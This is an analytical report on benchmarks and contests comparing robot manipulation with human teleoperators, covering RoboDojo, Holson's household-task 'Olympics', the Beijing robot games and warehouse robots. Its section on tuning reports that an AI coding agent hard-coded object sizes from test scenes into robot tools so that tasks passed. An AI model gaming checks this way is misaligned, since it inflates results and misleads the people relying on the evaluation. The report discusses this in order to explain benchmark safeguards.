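Agreement on such tests will take longer, partly because people want them for different purposes. POMDAR restricts the arm and keeps the palm from helping because designers want to test the fingers alone, whereas buyers care whether the job gets done, even if the robot braces a part against the table. One test can't serve both purposes well, so the field may need two.

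Either kind of test would have to produce the same result in different laboratories. The COMPARE community wants round-robin trials, in which several laboratories run the same test. For POMDAR, the laboratories could take turns testing a single ORCA hand. If it scored 0.6 in one and 0.8 in another, the gap would come mostly from the gloves and the operators, and nobody could use the benchmark to rank two hands whose scores differed by less than 0.2.

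## Benchmarks that compare autonomous robots with people

In POMDAR, a person controls every hand, so the score is weak evidence about autonomy. Researchers can test autonomy by keeping the same robot and replacing the person with a policy. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison of this kind. In July 2026, its expert teleoperators succeeded in every task on real robots, while the best policy succeeded in 12.8% of trials. Scores have risen rapidly since then, especially in simulation.

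### How RoboDojo works

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, all for a pair of robot arms with grippers. The simulated tasks fall into five categories. The 12 generalization tasks vary the objects and the scene. The eight precision tasks include inserting a key and plugging in a charger, and the eight long-horizon tasks require many steps in the right order. In the six memory tasks, the robot must act on something it can no longer see, such as an object that passed by on a conveyor belt. In the eight open tasks, the robot must apply familiar skills to goals that the training examples never covered.

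Each policy gets 100 training examples for every task outside the open category. It then attempts each simulated task 50 times, and most policies go through the whole test three times. The overall success rate is the average of the five categories' success rates, so a category with more tasks doesn't count for more.

The real tasks use three models of arm, with six tasks for each, and include capping a pen, hanging up mugs and packing a backpack. The tests take place in a curtained booth with fixed lamps and cameras to keep conditions the same for every policy. Before each trial, an evaluator lays a transparent picture of the intended scene over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match.

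Each policy gets ten trials per task. Three people score each video without knowing which policy it shows, giving partial credit for completed steps. The benchmark reports this score separately from the success rate. To succeed, the robot must finish within one and a half times the length of the slower training examples.

The human reference in simulation came from three experts, each with more than 1,000 hours of practice, who controlled the arms through virtual-reality equipment. The operators of the real robots each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and moved a matching arm that the robot's arm copied. Both groups had helped record the training examples.

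### The results in July 2026

The operators succeeded in 76.0% of the simulated trials, while the best of 30 policies, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, succeeded in 8.8%. On the real robots, the best of ten policies was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, which succeeded in 23 of 180 trials (12.8%). It stacked bowls in six of ten trials but never plugged in the charger. The second-best policy succeeded in 7.2% of trials. The worst never succeeded, and it moved so erratically that staff had to watch it closely.

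Many policies got partway through a task and then failed to detect an error. In the simulated key task, for example, they often failed to line up the key but made the insertion movement anyway.

The policies did far worse when the scene changed. Half the trials in the generalization category use the same kind of scene as the training examples. The other half change the background, lighting and objects, and add as many as 25 pieces of clutter. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's score, which includes partial credit, fell from 22.0 out of 100 in familiar scenes to 1.6 in changed ones. π0.5 fell from 20.9 to 5.8. A version of π0.5 with extra training in spatial perception fell least, from 21.3 to 7.0. Scores dropped even though every policy had access to 100 additional examples with varied scenes, recorded on simple pick-and-place movements.

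### What the operators' success proves

If a person can do a task by teleoperating a robot's arms, the arms must be strong, precise and fast enough for it. If a policy fails at the same task with the same arms, the cause must be in what it senses or how it decides to move. This is the main reason to use teleoperators as the human reference instead of people with bare hands.

Some of the gap between RoboDojo's operators and policies may also come from the cameras. The policies received images from one camera above the table and one on each wrist, while the operators may have stood next to the robot and looked at the table with both eyes, which makes depth much easier to judge. A stricter test would give the operators only the three camera images.

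The operators also had much more practice than the policy. The training examples for the real tasks total 17.9 hours, or about an hour per task, though π0.5 had already learned from other robots' data. The conclusion about the arms still holds, because one capable operator is enough to show that they can do the job. But the 87-point gap is between a policy and experienced operators. A newcomer might do badly, as the operator with an hour's practice did in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

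The operators' 100% score is partly a result of how the benchmark was built. Reviewers kept only successful training examples, so every real task is one that these operators could already do with grippers. If they couldn't record a task such as spinning a pen, the benchmark wouldn't include it. The score therefore isn't evidence that grippers are good enough for housework in general, and RoboDojo doesn't test fingered hands.

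It is much harder to say why an operator fails. Operators working in simulation succeeded in only 64% of precision trials, although almost anyone can plug in a charger by hand. The likely causes are the controllers, the lack of touch and the time limit. A policy that scores above 76% in simulation has therefore outperformed skilled people only when they are using an awkward interface.

### Simulated scores since July

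*XPolicyLab* (2026) reports that a policy called G0.5 led the simulation leaderboard on August 4 with 14.9%. The next big improvement came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model that had not been trained to control robots. It used camera images to choose one target position for a gripper at a time. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 22.5% of trials, more than any robot policy then on the leaderboard, but almost never succeeded when a task needed precision.

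Other teams then gave the same model better tools. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) let it write a few lines of code, run them, look at the result and write the next few. To locate a cup, for example, a separate program outlines it in images from several cameras and calculates its position, often to within a few millimetres. The model therefore never has to estimate distances from the images itself, which such models do badly. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 69.9% of trials with these tools and no task-specific help, and in 85.0% when it also had about a page of written guidance for each task outside the open category.

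The official leaderboard on October 30 had a different leader, Q0-Preview, with 68.9%. The table compares success rates in each category.

| Category | Teleoperators | Best overall policy, July | Q0-Preview, October | HexaShell with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 87.8% | 8.4% | 58.7% | 77.8% |
| Precision | 64.0% | 8.0% | 58.5% | 86.3% |
| Long-horizon | 74.3% | 14.9% | 58.5% | 82.9% |
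| Memory | 74.3% | 12.1% | 93.7% | 98.9% |
| Open | 79.8% | 0.6% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Average | 76.0% | 8.8% | 68.9% | 85.0% |

These results come close to directly testing the argument from teleoperation. The simulated arms stayed the same, but better control closed about 60 points of the 67-point gap in under four months. Weaker policies therefore caused at least that much of the gap in July.

HexaShell's average score is higher than the operators', and its lead is greatest in memory and precision. It scores ten points lower than they do in generalization, the category with changed scenes. Its high memory score is unsurprising, since a program can store the order of coloured blocks and look it up later.

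But HexaShell has an important advantage in this comparison because the simulation pauses during the model's reasoning, and only movements count towards the time limit. An operator in virtual reality normally has to think while the clock is running. Reasoning time matters a lot on a real robot. In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) timed a similar system as it stacked five blocks and took them down again. The task took 13.7 minutes, including 10.6 minutes of reasoning.

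HexaShell's developers also measured its 85.0% themselves, on published layouts, whereas RoboDojo's team produced the leaderboard figures using layouts that are not public. Wang and colleagues report that their own system scored 84.4% in an official evaluation, which would also beat the operators. However, their paper gives two different figures for the system's precision score, 74.0% and 91.5%, so HexaShell's result is safer to rely on.

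Models from several leading companies are missing from these comparisons. The July rankings and the October entries listed by Gao and colleagues do not include Genesis AI's GENE-26.5, Figure's Helix, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, or any model from Tesla, 1X or Generalist. The only Physical Intelligence models included are π0 and π0.5, the newer of which dates from 2025. Without a Generalist model, RoboDojo's results can't confirm or refute Florence's view that new backgrounds are basically solved for Generalist.

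They are probably absent partly because a verified place on the leaderboard originally required a team to publish its trained model and code. But RoboDojo lets companies test a model privately and has a separate track for results that outsiders can't reproduce, so a company that wanted to show that its robots match people could have its model tested without publishing it.

### Real robots since July

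Progress on the real tasks has been slower, though still fast for robotics. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that the best official result by September was 24.4%, from a policy called OpenWAM-α. In November, *SLA* (2026) reported an average of 46% on the 12 tasks for two of the three arm models. Its policy put objects into a safe in every trial and stood bottles up in 90%, but never made the bread or plugged in the charger. With the third model, it sorted objects in 40% of trials and never capped the pen or hung up the mugs. Its average over all 18 tasks must therefore be at least 33%, more than two and a half times π0.5's result in July.

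GPT-6 Astra did much worse on the real robots than in simulation. Its testers stopped for safety reasons before completing the official test. In the 33 trials they kept, it succeeded once, at stacking bowls. The sample is too small and patchy to give a reliable success rate, but it suggests that the model's simulated score did not carry over to real robots. π0.5 did better on the real tasks (12.8%) than on the simulated ones (6.9%). The two sets of tasks are different, so neither result measures how well a policy transfers from simulation to reality.

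Better tools seem to help on real robots too. HexaShell succeeded in 76 of 90 trials on nine real tasks, though the robot took a papaya off a plate in only 5 of 10 trials. However, its developers chose these tasks, most of which involved moving blocks, and another AI model judged whether each trial had succeeded.

Wang and colleagues let AI agents practise on a pair of real robot arms and rewrite their own control programs after each failure. The first success took from 1.5 hours of practice (putting blocks in a bowl) to 45 hours (pushing a T-shaped block into position). The finished programs ran much faster because they didn't call a language model. They stacked and unstacked five blocks in about three minutes.

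The agents had the most trouble inserting an Ethernet plug. After ten days, they still had no program that could do it on its own. With GPT-6 Astra making decisions between movements, the robot succeeded in 10 of 17 attempts, and one successful run took more than eight minutes. The team's average success rate of 91.1% over eight tasks is higher than RoboDojo's figures, but it includes attempts made while the programs were still changing and doesn't measure how finished programs perform on new scenes.

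Some failures come from the gripper rather than the model's decisions. In simulation, Gao and colleagues found that HexaShell succeeded in 91% of trials when no object slipped from the gripper and 46% when one did. It never managed to put tools away in a toolbox. A long tool held near its middle turned between the two fingertips as the arm lifted it, and then slid out. Kedia and colleagues described grippers having the same problem with hammers. Written guidance can't fix this, but a better grasp might.

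### How many trials a claim needs

Ten trials per task, as in RoboDojo's real tests, are few. Suppose a robot succeeds every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. The lower end of the 95% interval is the rate at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time:

*p* = 0.025^(1/*n*)

For ten successes in ten trials, the lower bound on the success rate is 69%, so a robot with that record could still fail almost a third of the time in the long run. Likewise, ten perfect trials by a human operator on one task would not show that the operator almost never fails. If all 180 trials across the 18 tasks succeeded, the lower bound on the average success rate would be 98%.

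Showing that a robot succeeds more than 99% of the time takes about 299 trials without a failure. A robot that succeeds exactly 99% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of doing this by luck (0.99²⁹⁹), and 5% is a common limit. At the stricter 2.5% limit used for the interval above, the test takes 368 trials. If the robot fails once, it takes 473 trials even at the 5% limit.

Such tests take many hours but are feasible. RoboDojo's staff can run 180 real trials in about 3.4 hours, including scene resets. At that pace, 299 trials of one task would take less than six hours, and 299 trials of each of the 18 tasks would take about 100 hours. These trials would still not measure how the robot performs over a working day, when parts heat up and wear.

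Middling success rates are also uncertain. Five successes in ten trials are consistent with a true rate from 19% to 81%. π0.5's 23 successes in 180 trials put its average rate between roughly 8% and 19%, so it was clearly far behind the operators. Telling two good policies apart takes many more trials. NVIDIA calculates that for a policy that succeeds about 90% of the time, 1,030 trials narrow the uncertainty to about two percentage points either way. It says that most published benchmarks don't run enough trials to compare two policies.

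Chen and colleagues checked how stable RoboDojo's results are by repeating the whole real-robot test three times with three policies. The overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. Results on single tasks varied much more, with a standard deviation of 23 points for π0.5 on putting objects into a safe. RoboDojo's overall averages therefore deserve much more trust than its results for any one task.

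Running more trials doesn't make up for having few tasks. A policy might do well on these 42 simulated tasks and badly on another 42 that are just as ordinary. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) therefore recalculates the average many times with randomly drawn sets of the tasks and reports how much it varies. This is a better guide to general ability, though it assumes the benchmark's tasks are a fair sample of what people want robots to do.

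### Saturation and tuning

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. RoboDojo's simulated half is quickly approaching saturation, and some similar benchmarks are nearly saturated, such as LIBERO-PRO and RoboTwin 2.0, where HexaShell scores 96.7% and 96.8%. Similarly, the operators' perfect score on RoboDojo's real tasks doesn't show how much harder the tasks could get before people began to fail.

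Designers can respond by making tasks harder, but this changes what a low score means. *ManiLadder*, a simulated benchmark with four levels of difficulty, adjusted each task until two standard policies scored within a chosen range. Policies therefore do badly on the upper levels by design. Such a benchmark is useful for tracking progress, but without a human reference, a low score doesn't show how far robots are from people.

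A high score can mislead if developers have tuned their system to the test. In an earlier version of HexaShell, for example, an AI agent wrote or repaired tools for a task after each failure, then tried the same layout again. After 769 rounds, it had produced about 78,000 lines of code. Gao and colleagues found that the agent had copied the sizes of objects in the test scenes into the tools for seven tasks, when the robot should have measured them. When they reran the finished tools on the layouts used to develop them, the tools passed only 36%.

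These tools averaged 46.9% on hidden layouts and did no better on familiar ones. Memorizing the familiar layouts would usually have raised their scores there, so the larger problem was probably fragile code that had passed once by luck or that later repairs had broken.

It is less clear whether HexaShell's written guidance counts as tuning. According to the page on plugging in a charger, the model should hold the charger level and not let go until it is seated. With this advice, successes rose from 9 of 30 to 28 of 30. Human operators learn such things through practice, so giving them to a model seems fair. Other pages explain what the benchmark accepts as success where the instructions are unclear, such as whether a shifted box still counts as aligned. That knowledge raises the score without making the robot more dexterous.

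RoboDojo has several safeguards. Its team runs the official tests, and a non-profit foundation maintains the leaderboard without company funding. From the start, the team tested each entry on hidden layouts and rejected it if its scores on the hidden and published layouts differed too much. By October, the official scores that Gao and colleagues cite came from hidden layouts alone. The team releases videos of the trials so outsiders can look for odd behaviour, and entrants can appeal against a score.

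Developers can also add their own safeguards. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* uses one set of layouts for practice, a second to choose the best version of its system and a third for the reported result. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) counts only the first official score for each case and treats a missing score as a failure, which stops developers from discarding bad runs.

### Other benchmarks for policies

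Several other benchmarks cover things RoboDojo leaves out, particularly fingered hands and a wider range of laboratories. None of the five listed below RoboDojo in the table is built around a comparison with people.

| Benchmark | Setting | End tool | Role of people | Tasks and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | Simulation and real robots | Grippers | Expert teleoperators are the reference: 76.0% in simulation, 100% on real robots | 42 simulated tasks, best official rate 68.9%; 18 real tasks, best reported rate at least 33% |
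| DexJoCo | Simulation | Fingered hands | Teleoperators recorded the training examples | 11 tasks |
| DexArena | Simulation | Three fingered hands and a gripper | Teleoperators recorded the training examples | 10 long tasks, split into 30 stages; success rate over 50 attempts |
| ManipulationNet | Real robots | Each laboratory's choice | Reviewers check results from laboratories | Short tasks with standard kits of objects |
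| RoboArena | Real robots | Grippers | Volunteers compare policies in pairs | A ranking of policies |
| RoboChallenge | Real robots | Grippers | Teleoperators recorded the training examples | 30 tasks |

Of these benchmarks, *DexArena* (Ping, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to dexterity. It splits each long task into stages that a policy can also attempt separately, with the same objects and the same definition of success. If a policy can do each stage separately but fails at the whole task, it has trouble moving from one stage to the next. If it can't turn a screw even as a separate stage, the problem is finger skill.

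DexArena also shows why fingers are hard to simulate. Ping and colleagues replayed each recorded training example from the same starting position and released only those that succeeded again. Some failed because tiny differences in the simulator's contact calculations added up during the movement. An error that hardly matters when a gripper carries a block can make a hand drop the object it is turning.

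ManipulationNet avoids simulation by sending the same kit of objects to laboratories around the world. According to *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026), earlier benchmarks involved trade-offs. Simulations are open to everyone but not realistic. Competitions are realistic and well supervised, but few teams can attend. Standard sets of objects are realistic and easy to share, but nobody checks whether each laboratory followed the rules. To check this, ManipulationNet's software gives the instructions during the test and sends the results to a central server, where people review them. Each laboratory uses its own robot, so ManipulationNet, like DexBench, tests the whole system.

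RoboArena relies on volunteers, who run two policies on the same task and compare them. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that some volunteers didn't finish their assigned comparisons, and that the leaderboard now marks policies with few trials. NVIDIA says that the ranking on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, closely matches RoboArena's, which suggests that people may be able to choose between policies without a robot. But a ranking can't show whether the best policy is near human level, because the order would be the same if every policy were twice as good. RoboArena's volunteers could test this by including a teleoperator among the policies they compare, without telling the judges which one it was.

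## Challenges whose tasks were set in advance

RoboDojo's designers, not the competing teams, choose its tasks, but they test only a few models of arm in a curtained booth. Public challenges set tasks for any robot, often in ordinary rooms. Success is much stronger evidence when an outsider chose the task beforehand than when the robot's maker did. Suppose one robot can do ten of 100 common household tasks, and another can do those ten and 80 more. Both makers could publish clips of the same ten tasks. If an outsider picks 15 of the 100 at random before anyone tries them, the first robot should manage one or two and the second 13 or 14.

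When tasks are set in advance, readers can also see which ones a robot failed or skipped, and a team can't relax the definition of success afterwards. Teams can still train for the tasks once they are public.

### Benjie Holson's humanoid "Olympics"

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household tasks for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with videos of himself doing them. That summer's World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing had disappointed him because he thought people mainly want robots to do their chores.

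Holson chose tasks that would require robots to overcome their existing limits. Robots could already learn a short activity, such as folding a towel, by copying hundreds of teleoperated examples. But these robots had no sense of touch and no feedback about force at the wrist. They could do little with their fingers except open and close them, and he guessed that they were accurate to between one and three centimetres.

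The list was therefore partly a prediction of what robots would soon learn to do, as he explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He expected robots to complete some bronze tasks within a month or two, silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the most difficult after a year or a year and a half. The dress shirt task was an exception, which his original post put three to ten years away.

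To win a medal, a team had to send an uncut, real-time video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. The first robot to do a task won, and a later one could also claim a medal if it was at least 25% faster. The rules did not limit the number of attempts or require unfamiliar objects.

| Event | Medal | Task | First claimed by |
|---|---|---|---|
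| Doors | Bronze | Enter through a push door with a round knob | IHMC Robotics |
| | Silver | Enter through a self-closing push door with a lever handle | Unclaimed |
| | Gold | Enter through a self-closing pull door with a lever handle | Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Bronze | Fold a T-shirt that starts inside out | Physical Intelligence |
| | Silver | Turn a sock inside out | Physical Intelligence |
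| | Gold | Straighten the sleeve of a dress shirt, hang it up and fasten a button | Unclaimed |
| Tools | Bronze | Clean a window with a spray bottle and paper towels | Physical Intelligence |
| | Silver | Make a peanut butter sandwich and cut it in half | Physical Intelligence |
| | Gold | Find the right key on a ring and turn it in a lock | Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
| Fingertips | Bronze | Roll a pair of matched socks | Sunday Robotics |
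| | Silver | Use a dog-waste bag | Physical Intelligence |
| | Gold | Peel an orange without a tool | Unclaimed |
| Water and grease | Bronze | Wet a sponge and wipe a worktop | Physical Intelligence |
| | Silver | Clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand | Physical Intelligence |
| | Gold | Wash a greasy pan | Physical Intelligence |

Several tasks are harder than they sound. To open a dog-waste bag, a person slides its two layers apart between the fingertips. Holson doubted that most robot hands could make this motion. In the task with keys, someone drops a ring with at least two keys and a keychain into the robot's hand, and the robot must bring the right key into position without putting the ring down.

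### Who won the medals

IHMC Robotics, a research group in Florida, won the first medal in October 2025, when its robot got through the round-knob door in 18 seconds. Holson had expected someone to do this by December.

On 22 December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) presented videos of ten more tasks. Scientific American credits the company with 11, apparently because it counts peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool. Physical Intelligence doesn't count that task because the rules forbade tools. Sunday Robotics won the bronze medal for rolling socks.

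Physical Intelligence took a model already trained on many other robot tasks and trained it further on each new one. Most tasks used less than nine hours of new data, and turning the sock inside out used about eight. The resulting policies succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps. The company says it could have done more to raise these rates.

Its key task was easier than Holson's because the robot picked the key up from a table and could use both grippers to turn it round. The company's post gives no time, but Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* puts it at 66 seconds. A person would probably need 10 to 15 seconds, so the robot took roughly five times as long.

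### How much the early results prove

Holson knew the field well, but in a sequel, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, he wrote that robots had completed nearly all of the tasks about 15 months sooner than he expected. Physical Intelligence had not treated the challenge as a major project and spent most of its effort on collecting data.

For comparison, the company gave the same task-specific training to a standard model that had learned from images and text but not from robots. That model never completed a task, and got through 9% of the steps on average. Experience with other robot tasks therefore made it possible to learn a difficult chore from about a day's worth of recordings. This is real progress, and Holson, who previously thought home robots were at least 15 years away, now thinks they are at least six years away.

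But one model accounted for ten of the 12 medals, so its success is closer to one surprise than to ten. Holson had also misjudged what the tasks required. He told Scientific American that he had expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. In comments quoted by *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he said he had also expected keys and socks to require hands with many fingers. Physical Intelligence's robots used simple grippers and had no force sensors. Their wrist cameras showed how the rubber fingertips and the objects bent, so the policy could estimate how hard the gripper was pressing.

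The early finish therefore came partly from better policies and partly from tasks that needed less dexterity than Holson thought. The lower requirement makes a cheap sandwich-making robot more feasible, but it also makes the medals weaker evidence of progress toward human-like hands.

Holson's sequel lists four challenges as still unclaimed:

- entering through the self-closing push door
- hanging up the dress shirt
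- peeling the orange without a tool
- using the key with one hand, after someone drops it into that hand

The last three depend heavily on the robot's hand. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without help. Using a key with one hand requires in-hand manipulation, which the company avoided by using two grippers. The push door probably remains unclaimed for lack of interest, since the company's robot had already got through the harder pull door.

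ROBOTERA, which Chinese reports call Xingdong Era, may since have peeled the orange. GMT8 Press's *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported on 10 April that the company had done so without tools. According to Machine Heart, the peeling took 1 minute 47 seconds, and its robot also used the key in 49 seconds, which would be just fast enough for a medal under the 25% rule. Both reports describe first places in a competition, but neither quotes Holson confirming them. His undated sequel may have come out before the claim.

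Holson's medals require only one recorded success. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has about a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts. If it attempted ten such tasks once each, it would complete all ten about once in 700 runs. Physical Intelligence deserves credit for publishing its success rates, which the medals did not require.

The results also don't show that Physical Intelligence's policies transfer to new conditions. Holson warned that they might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimates that each step towards more general ability takes about ten times as much data. A task that needs nine hours of recordings at first would need about 900 hours after two such steps.

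A stricter version of the challenge could test this cheaply. Holson could mail each team a sealed box of unfamiliar socks, keys and a lock, and ask for an uncut video of the first ten attempts. Teams could still train for the task, but not for those particular objects, and they would have to publish their failures.

### The second round

Holson's sequel sets 15 harder tasks, several of which test abilities that the first round left out:

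| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg and slide it onto a plate | Separate the yolk using the shell |
| Tools | Clean up spilled ketchup | Hammer in a nail | Wind and throw a yo-yo |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Fit a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback held in the hand | Deal, sort and lay down a poker hand |
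| Whole body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the rubbish | Get into a car and buckle up |

Catching an egg and throwing a yo-yo require speed, which no task in the first round did. In the nail task, the robot must use a standard hammer and leave the nail's head flush with the wood. That is a much better test of hammering than following the tool's path, which Kedia and colleagues measured.

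Holson also tightened one definition of success. Some readers had complained that the first-round robots waved a sponge around without cleaning much, so the ketchup task requires a counter with no residue. He still requires an uncut video, but it no longer has to play at real speed, because he had given up on getting companies to post real-speed ones.

The time limit remains generous. A robot gets 46 minutes to put on a duvet cover, ten times what Holson needed. His post names no winners for the second round, so nobody can yet compare its pace with that of the first.

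### Contests with judges

When judges watch live, a team can't film 20 attempts and submit the best one. The largest such contest so far, the second World Humanoid Robot Games, took place in Beijing in August 2026. According to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026), 666 teams brought 2,056 robots, and the organisers added 21 contests based on work in places such as factories, hotels and homes.

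Judges in these contests scored the result. In the restaurant contest, a robot picked up a snack with tongs, put it in a microwave and turned the dial to five minutes. It lost points if the timer was off by more than a minute, and could lose more for spilling a drink.

Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) reports that 38 teams competed in the household contest, held in a Beijing apartment. Teams could earn 75 points for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes, and 125 for washing and hanging laundry. At some point a voice told the robot to stop, bring in a parcel and then return to its chores, which a robot that could only replay a fixed routine would fail to do.

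Teams could use teleoperation, but it halved their score. If a person intervened even once, the judges treated the whole run as teleoperated. A flawless teleoperated run in the household contest would therefore earn 150 of 300 points, and an autonomous robot that did slightly more than half the work would beat it. This rule rewards autonomy, but it also means that the top-ranked robot may not have done the most housework.

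The Games included a separate competition for fingered hands, with eight tasks such as picking up beans with tweezers, weighing powder and connecting flexible cables. Agilink, whose hand embroidered silk in a company video, won seven gold medals. But according to *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), by the glove maker MANUS, operators wearing MANUS gloves controlled Agilink's hand in at least five of the winning runs: cable connection, unboxing, fixing nails, opening bottles and prying off lids.

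During the Games, CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) described the cable contest as a test of vision, alignment and force control. In Agilink's winning run, the operator supplied much of that skill. The result is still good evidence about the hand, and better evidence than the silk video, because the hand had to finish within five minutes in front of a jury.

In an office contest, many robots completed some simpler tasks on their own, such as arranging nameplates, printing documents and shredding paper, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that the humanoids broke records in events such as sprinting but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails.

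A gold medal at the Games shows only that a robot did better than its rivals. To judge whether the robot is commercially viable, a buyer would also need to know how often it finished the task and how long a person would have taken. A Beijing official, Liu Weiliang, therefore overstated the results in telling Xinhua that performance at the Games "provides evidence of commercial viability".

Daily News' *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026), a fuller version of the Xinhua report, gives a more cautious view from Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree. He says that well-trained policies can succeed almost every time in controlled settings, but that their performance can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the hardest thing for a robot is to notice that something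 has gone wrong and decide what to do next. Contests in real rooms are useful partly because many things can go wrong in them.

Other competitions have controlled the conditions more tightly. The AGIBOT World Challenge drew 526 teams, and the finalists in Vienna all used the same model of humanoid, according to eWeek's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings* (2026). With identical hardware, differences in score come mostly from the policies. At a contest in Zhuhai, China, in October 2025, 20 teams reached the final, and a team called Omni-Mani kept its title in the household category, according to PolyU (2025), the Hong Kong university where a team member studies. Winning twice is better evidence of skill than winning once, but it doesn't measure how far the team's robot is from human performance.

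## Records from workplaces and homes

A buyer learns more from robots that already work in warehouses, laundries, factories and homes than from contests, because contests last minutes and working shifts last hours. Rivière and Denain (2026) surveyed this evidence for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. They defined 11 manipulation tasks and asked what the best robot of any shape could do in each without human control, considering its reliability, speed, cost, practical limits and transfer.

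They then put each task at one of five stages:

- **Early research:** robots have done only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in the laboratory:** individual skills work, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in the laboratory:** most of the necessary skills work fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task for real, in a few places or within a narrow scope.
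- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially and meet the industry's standards of safety and quality.

The last column of the table applies the same criteria to evidence from the rest of the year.

| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place varied warehouse items | Production deployment | Unchanged |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in the laboratory | Close to pilot deployment |
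| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the laboratory | Unchanged, though towels alone are further on |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the laboratory | Unchanged, with better evidence of transfer |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Unchanged |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits | Unchanged |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | No clear change |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits | Unchanged |
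| Water plants | Significant limits | No clear change |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | On the border of the next stage |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Unchanged |

Robot cooking has advanced since the most capable system that Rivière and Denain describe, for which people peeled and cut the ingredients beforehand. Genesis AI's robot completed a routine of more than 20 steps and cut up the tomato itself. But Rivière and Denain's test also requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten examples. Two companies, Generalist and Skild AI, announced in late summer that their models could learn a new task from a single example, according to Understanding AI. If the models can do this with recipes, cooking will leave the bottom stage.

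Robotic furniture assembly has not improved. In February the best example was a Berkeley robot that positioned planks while a person drove all the screws. Robots also still have trouble using tools. In Beijing, for example, humanoids struggled to hammer nails. More than seven months after Holson set his second-round tasks, which include hammering a nail and taking out the rubbish, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them.

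Cables and small objects remain hard for autonomous robots to handle, especially when they are unfamiliar. One robot inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each, but the ports were easy to reach. Another threaded shoelaces through eyelets 83% of the time, but took about five times as long as a person. Like the robots that turned keys, it was not shown to work with unfamiliar objects.

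### Amazon's Vulcan

Rivière and Denain classify only one manipulation task, warehouse picking, as in production. Their examples are Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, and Vulcan, a robot arm that Amazon uses to stow goods on fabric shelves and remove them. Based on interviews with roboticists, they estimate that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

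*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports Amazon's own results from 100,000 attempts by robots to stow an item in a working warehouse. People checked the outcomes and found that the robots succeeded in 85.9% of attempts. In another 9.3%, the item didn't go in, but the robot kept hold of it and could send it back for another try. The remaining 4.8% were defects that needed correcting, mostly items that fell on the floor (3.8% of all attempts). The robots damaged something in 0.2% of attempts.

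The gap may be partly because the roboticists ignored attempts that a robot could repeat, or had easier jobs in mind. Vulcan may also have improved since. But even without the repeatable attempts, about 5% of Vulcan's stows went wrong in early 2025, so its success rate was not "over 99%".

In March 2025, Vulcan robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. The robots were 8% slower by these figures, although Inbound Logistics' *Enter* reports that Vulcan is slightly faster than the average person. In a separate trial, a better program for choosing which item to put where raised the stowing rate by about 7%, which would almost close the gap.

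It achieves this without a hand. Amazon compares the tool at the end of the arm to "a ruler stuck onto a hair straightener". The system divides the job among several machines:

1. A person checks each item, sets aside unsuitable ones such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One person feeds three robots.
2. Cameras estimate how much room each shelf compartment has behind its elastic bands, and a program matches one of up to 32 waiting items to a compartment.
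3. A spinning foam disc turns the item to the right angle, so the arm never has to turn it in its grip.
4. A separate hook pulls the elastic bands open.
5. The "ruler" pushes the compartment's contents aside if necessary, and small conveyor belts in the "straightener" feed the item in.

Hudson and colleagues say that people are still faster at rearranging a compartment's contents. Vulcan keeps up because its machines work in parallel and it usually avoids rearranging. About four-fifths of its attempts used space that was already free, and 91% of those succeeded. When it had to push things aside, only 67% of attempts succeeded.

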